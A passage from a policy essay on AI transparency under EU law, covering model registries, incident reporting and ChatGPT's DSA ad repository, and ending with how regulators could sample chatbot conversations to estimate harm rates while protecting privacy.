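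Hadfield and colleagues would have developers disclose this information only to the government, under a duty of confidentiality. They contrast this with the draft AI Act of the time, which would have put such models in a public database. McKernon and colleagues also want a registry that is "pragmatically confidential and secure". They have a better case for secrecy than Amazon had against its ad repository, because the General Court could point out that an ad's content is public by nature, which is not true of a model's training methods.

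Both proposals nevertheless give outsiders a way to notice a missing entry. Hadfield and colleagues propose making it illegal to use an unregistered model, and McKernon and colleagues propose requiring businesses that use frontier models to check that they are registered. Every business customer would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Customers only need to know whether a model is registered, so the details of its entry can stay secret. The main penalty for not registering would be the loss of customers, backed by fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover.

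This is probably a stronger check than anything in Article 39, since an advertiser loses nothing when its ad is missing from a repository. But it works only for models that have customers. A company could use a powerful model internally for months without outsiders knowing, and the 2024 proposal would not require an entry before public deployment. Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to expose bad actors, because honest developers will comply and the rest will stand out. But an unregistered model will stand out only if the authorities find out about it some other way.

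### Incidents that nobody sees

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

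Incident reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the July regulation, some go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, which passes the information to the provider's national authority. This applies when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions, and when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The regulation requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliance and fines, but not the reports.

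The AI Incident Database is open to everyone. Since 2020 it has collected reports from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group reports about the same event. Each entry names the alleged developer and user of the system and the people harmed. Because it relies mostly on news articles, the database is a good record of the AI failures that journalists have noticed, but it doesn't reliably show how many failures occur.

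An unreported incident is harder to detect than an ad missing from a repository because no one may have recognised it as an incident. An ad has to appear on someone's screen to have any effect, so a sample of users can capture it. An AI system can harm people who don't know it exists. Suppose a hiring program rejects 60% of applicants over 50 and 45% of equally qualified younger ones. Each older applicant sees only a rejection, which might well have been fair. The pattern is visible only in the combined records, which the employer or the provider holds. Because the reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, a provider that never looks for such patterns will have less to report.

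Researchers could use the overlap between two independent lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The second list then includes 15% of the incidents on the first. If it also includes 15% of all incidents, there were about 1,000, and 680 are on neither list. Incident databases often rely on the same news stories, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Incidents that leave no trace outside the company can't appear on either list.

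Authorities could run a simpler test by checking whether providers reported the incidents in a public database that fall under Article 73. This resembles the comparison of feeds with ad archives, but it would show only how well companies report incidents that have already become public. Another option is to let more people file reports. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports from healthcare professionals and consumers, as well as manufacturers, about harm from drugs and medical devices. If a doctor reports a harm and the manufacturer doesn't, the regulator can see the omission.

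### Precedents the proposals cite

These designs mostly draw on precedents from older industries. Hadfield and colleagues refer to the registration of companies, securities dealers, and firms or laboratories that handle nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues describe the FDA's registers, the EU's register of chemicals, and US registers of nuclear products and dangerous biological agents. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, modeled it on aviation's accident records. None of them describes the designs as derived from ad libraries, so the connection to Article 39 is an analogy.

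The July regulation connects the AI Act to the Digital Services Act (DSA), but not through ad repositories. It makes the AI Office responsible for AI systems that are built into very large platforms and search engines, or that qualify as one themselves. The risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires are the starting point for these systems.

The older registers also depend less on the public. US officials inspect the organisations registered to handle dangerous biological agents and run background checks on key staff. An inspector can find an undeclared freezer of pathogens, just as a sample of users' feeds can reveal ads missing from a repository. The proposed AI registries are similar in form to these older registers, but their value would depend heavily on whether anyone carries out inspections.

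### Who benefits from a register

Peljto and colleagues review several versions of the common objection that disclosure alone changes little. Cath and Jansen warned of "ethics theater" in 2022, because the pioneering registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. Kemper and Kolkman argued in 2019 that transparency needs an audience able to use it, and Leerssen and colleagues made a similar argument about ad archives. Dutch oversight bodies and campaigners told Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use to them. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

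One reply is that a register can be useful even if few members of the public read it, or if nobody consults it until something goes wrong. Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Hadfield and colleagues would use a registry to build expertise inside government and to let officials know who is responsible for a model. McKernon and colleagues compare this with company registration, which lets a claimant or prosecutor find out where to serve legal papers.

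The evidence for this reply is thin. Nieuwenhuizen studied public bodies, and a company that wants to sell its product quickly may treat the form as a chore. The reply would also justify a register that the public can't read, and the July regulation moves partly in that direction. A provider that exempts its system must still write down its reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them, but a journalist who doubts the exemption will find only the legal condition the provider chose.

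## Archives of AI outputs and the ChatGPT advertising repository

Article 39 will soon apply to an AI service, ChatGPT, because OpenAI now sells ads there. Article 39 doesn't require anyone to archive what an AI system produces for its users.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that the ads would reach 31 European countries in late August, six months after the first tests in the United States. Only users on the free and low-cost Go plans see them. More than 100,000 advertisers worldwide had used the service by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

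On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had contained only Google Search and Bing. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. This is more than three times the threshold for designation, even though OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page counts only people who use the search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call these people a slice of the chatbot's European users.

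OpenAI must publish an ad repository once the new duties apply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and PPC Land puts it at the end of December 2026. There was no sign of a working repository in early December, but OpenAI did not yet have to provide one. The DSA doesn't yet apply in Norway, one of the 31 countries, so OpenAI could leave out ads that ran only there.

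### A question, an answer and an ad

Suppose a woman in Austria tells ChatGPT that she has slept badly since her divorce, can't cover her rent and needs a plan for her debts. ChatGPT drafts a monthly budget and suggests calling a debt advice service. An ad for a loan from Lindenkredit, a fictional lender, appears below the answer.

| Part of the exchange | In the repository? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
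| The ad, the lender, the payer and the dates | Yes | Article 39 lists them |
| The audience the lender chose, such as adults in Austria | Yes | Article 39 requires the main targeting parameters |
| The number of people who saw the ad | Yes | The woman counts towards the total |
| Why OpenAI's system showed the ad in this conversation | Probably not | Article 39 covers the intended audience, not how the system picks viewers |
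| Any check on whether the conversation was too sensitive for ads | No | Article 39 doesn't list it |
| Her question | No | It is her personal data |
| The answer | No | Nobody paid for it |

The fourth row could omit the most important fact about the ad. If Lindenkredit asked OpenAI to show the ad in conversations about debt, the repository should probably include that criterion. But the lender could target all adults in Austria and pay OpenAI to find the people most likely to apply for a loan. If the system learned that people in distress apply most often, the entry would still list the target as "adults in Austria". This case is realistic because campaigns billed per click or optimised for an outcome make up most of ChatGPT's ad business, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*.

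Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that OpenAI's guardrails check whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable or sensitive before an ad appears. The guardrails might have blocked the Lindenkredit ad. But outsiders couldn't use the repository to tell how often they fail, because it won't show the conversations in which ads appeared.

OpenAI also says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. The repository can't confirm this by itself, but it would help researchers test it. They could ask ChatGPT for loan recommendations every day and use the dates in the repository to see whether Lindenkredit came up more often after its campaign began. They would need to compare it with other lenders, because ChatGPT's recommendations also change for unrelated reasons.

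Researchers could check whether the repository is complete, as they have for other services, but volunteers would need a tool that records the ad without the surrounding conversation.

### Ads that use sensitive information

The DSA prohibits ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. The Next Web points out that this ban is written for providers of online platforms, whereas the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. No authority had publicly settled whether the ban applies to ChatGPT.

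The structure of the law suggests that the ban in Article 26 doesn't apply to ChatGPT. Prighter's *Advertising on online platforms* shows that Article 26 belongs to a section on "providers of online platforms". Article 28, which bans profiling minors for ads, is in the same section. Article 39, in the version published by the Council of the EU, names both platforms and search engines, so the lawmakers evidently knew how to include both. PPC Land lists Articles 26 and 28 among the rules that apply after designation. This is right for Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day, but doubtful for ChatGPT.

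OpenAI must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts the use of sensitive data but allows it in some cases, such as with a person's explicit consent. The DSA's ban has no such exception, according to European Data Protection Board guidelines described by PPC Land. A social network therefore could not target ads based on a member's depression even if she agreed, but ChatGPT perhaps could.

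It is also unclear what counts as profiling in a chatbot. A pharmacy can advertise next to an article on diabetes without knowing anything about the reader, but in ChatGPT the text next to the ad may be the user's own description of her illness. When the European ads began, OpenAI selected them by conversation topic, general location and device type, PPC Land reports. The topic can be as revealing as a profile, though OpenAI might call this contextual advertising. OpenAI also says ads may draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on the country and their settings, according to The Next Web.

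Designating ChatGPT as a platform would have closed the gap, but The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that it could also have given OpenAI the legal protection that platforms have for content their users post. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing EU rules can prevent ads that target sensitive information people share with AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026).

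Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must cover its advertising system in its yearly risk assessment, which gives the Commission another way to intervene. If the ads exploited vulnerable people, the Commission could challenge OpenAI's safeguards. But this would take longer than enforcing a ban, and OpenAI would be the first to judge which risks are serious.

### Opening the answers to outsiders

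Bad advice about debt could harm the woman in Austria more than the ad below it, but the repository would hold only the ad. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, Nicholas (2024) examined three ways researchers could learn how people use AI systems: users could donate their conversations, companies could publish transparency reports, or companies could share data with researchers directly.

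Users can donate their conversations to researchers without the company's cooperation. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations, and gathered about a million. But people who know that researchers will read their messages may use another account for their most personal questions. Their consent also doesn't cover other people they write about, such as ex-husbands, patients and colleagues.

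*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea that companies should report regularly on their foundation models, the large AI models on which developers build many products. The proposal drew on the reports that social media companies publish about matters such as content removal, and it acknowledged them as a model, but it did not do the same for ad repositories. It used 100 indicators, ranging from training data to how people use the finished model, and was meant to make reporting routine while the industry was still young.

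Companies have not made much progress since. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on such indicators, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the criteria changed, but the 2025 edition found that companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models and the effects of that use.

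Some companies publish their own figures. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose the conversations or decided which ones to count.

The DSA will turn parts of these proposals into legal duties for ChatGPT. OpenAI will have to publish its risk assessments and audit reports, but may remove confidential information from the public versions. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors, public health or elections. According to the Council of the EU's text, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger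 trade secrets or the security of its service.

Researchers may not get conversations this way. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the ordinary chat function counts as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The process can also be discouraging. Germany's regulator had received eight such applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. Researchers who haven't been vetted have a simpler right of access, but it covers only data already public on the service, which excludes private conversations.

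### Why conversations are hard to archive

An ad may reach 400,000 people but needs only one repository entry, whereas ChatGPT generates each answer for one person and may answer the same question differently the next day. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each received ten answers, a full archive would grow by more than 12 billion entries a week, almost all of them harmless.

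Privacy is the more serious problem. Ads are public, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is closer to a letter or a visit to the doctor. An ad repository can leave out viewers' personal data, but the content of a conversation is often itself personal data. Removing names wouldn't be enough, because a neighbour might still recognise the writer from a mention of a small town, a rare illness and a recent divorce.

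Even for ads, an archive of separate items can miss harm that builds up across them. The Australian researchers Carah, Hayden and colleagues (2024) argue in *Observing "Tuned" Advertising on Digital Platforms* that platforms adapt the sequence of ads to each person, which archives that list ads one at a time can't show. Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling sees 30 betting ads in a week, and gets more each time he lingers on one. Every ad may be lawful and listed in the repository, but no entry shows that the same man saw all 30.

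This criticism applies even more strongly to single chatbot answers, since each one depends on what came before. "You're right to trust your instincts" is ordinary encouragement for someone choosing a university course, but dangerous for someone who has spent three weeks telling the chatbot that his family is poisoning him. Storing whole conversations would solve part of the problem and show how an exchange developed, which an ad repository can't do. But a chatbot may remember earlier conversations, so researchers might need weeks of one person's messages to understand what went wrong. A longer record would also make that person easier to recognise.

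### A random sample

A full archive may be unnecessary for finding out how common a harm is. Researchers could estimate this from a random sample of conversations, as regulators could estimate how common scam ads are from a random sample of ads.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a particular harm, such as dangerous medical advice. If researchers draw *n* conversations independently and classify them correctly, the standard error of their estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate, here 0.001. About 95% of estimates will be within two standard errors of the true rate.

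| Conversations sampled | Harmful ones expected | Usual range of the estimate, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 400,000 | 400 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

If about one in 1,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. A sample of 100,000 is enough to tell whether the rate has doubled since last year. It would be enough even if ChatGPT had billions of conversations, because the required sample size hardly depends on the total. But equally precise figures for each of the 27 member states would require 2.7 million conversations.

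People can't easily read 100,000 conversations, so researchers would probably use software to sort them. Suppose 100 of the conversations are harmful, and the software flags 90% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so anyone who counts the flags will overestimate the number of harmful conversations about elevenfold. Human reviewers can correct this by reading the 1,089 flagged conversations. The ten the software missed are much harder to find among the remaining 98,911, so researchers would also have to test the software on known examples of harmful conversations.

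OpenAI would have to supply the conversations and could leave some out, as platforms can with ad repositories. As a safeguard, OpenAI could fix a list of conversation numbers before the regulator draws a random sample from it. Volunteers could then check that their own conversations were on the list. If OpenAI had left out 2% of all conversations, a check of 200 random ones would find at least one missing 98% of the time. But if it had left out only the harmful conversations, and these made up one in 1,000, the same check would find one missing just 18% of the time.

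The sample would need much stronger privacy protection than an ad repository:

- OpenAI should remove names, contact details and account numbers before anyone else sees the conversations.
- Reviewers should work on a secure system that doesn't let them copy the text, under a duty of confidentiality, and the operator should delete the sample after a fixed period.
- The public should see only totals. Researchers can add a small random number to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person was in the sample, a technique called differential privacy.

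The last measure would reduce accuracy only slightly. In a sample of 100,000 people with one conversation each, a common setting would typically change a count of 100 harmful conversations by one or two, while chance alone changes it by about ten. The measure wouldn't stop reviewers from reading private messages from people who may not have agreed to it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the knowledge is worth this intrusion.

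Unlike a public archive, a sample also wouldn't let the woman in Austria find out whether others had received the same bad advice, or let a journalist look up a particular answer. It would be of little use for very rare harms. If one conversation in ten million helped someone build a weapon, researchers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including even one such case. For harms like these, regulators would have to rely on the company's own monitoring and on incident reports.
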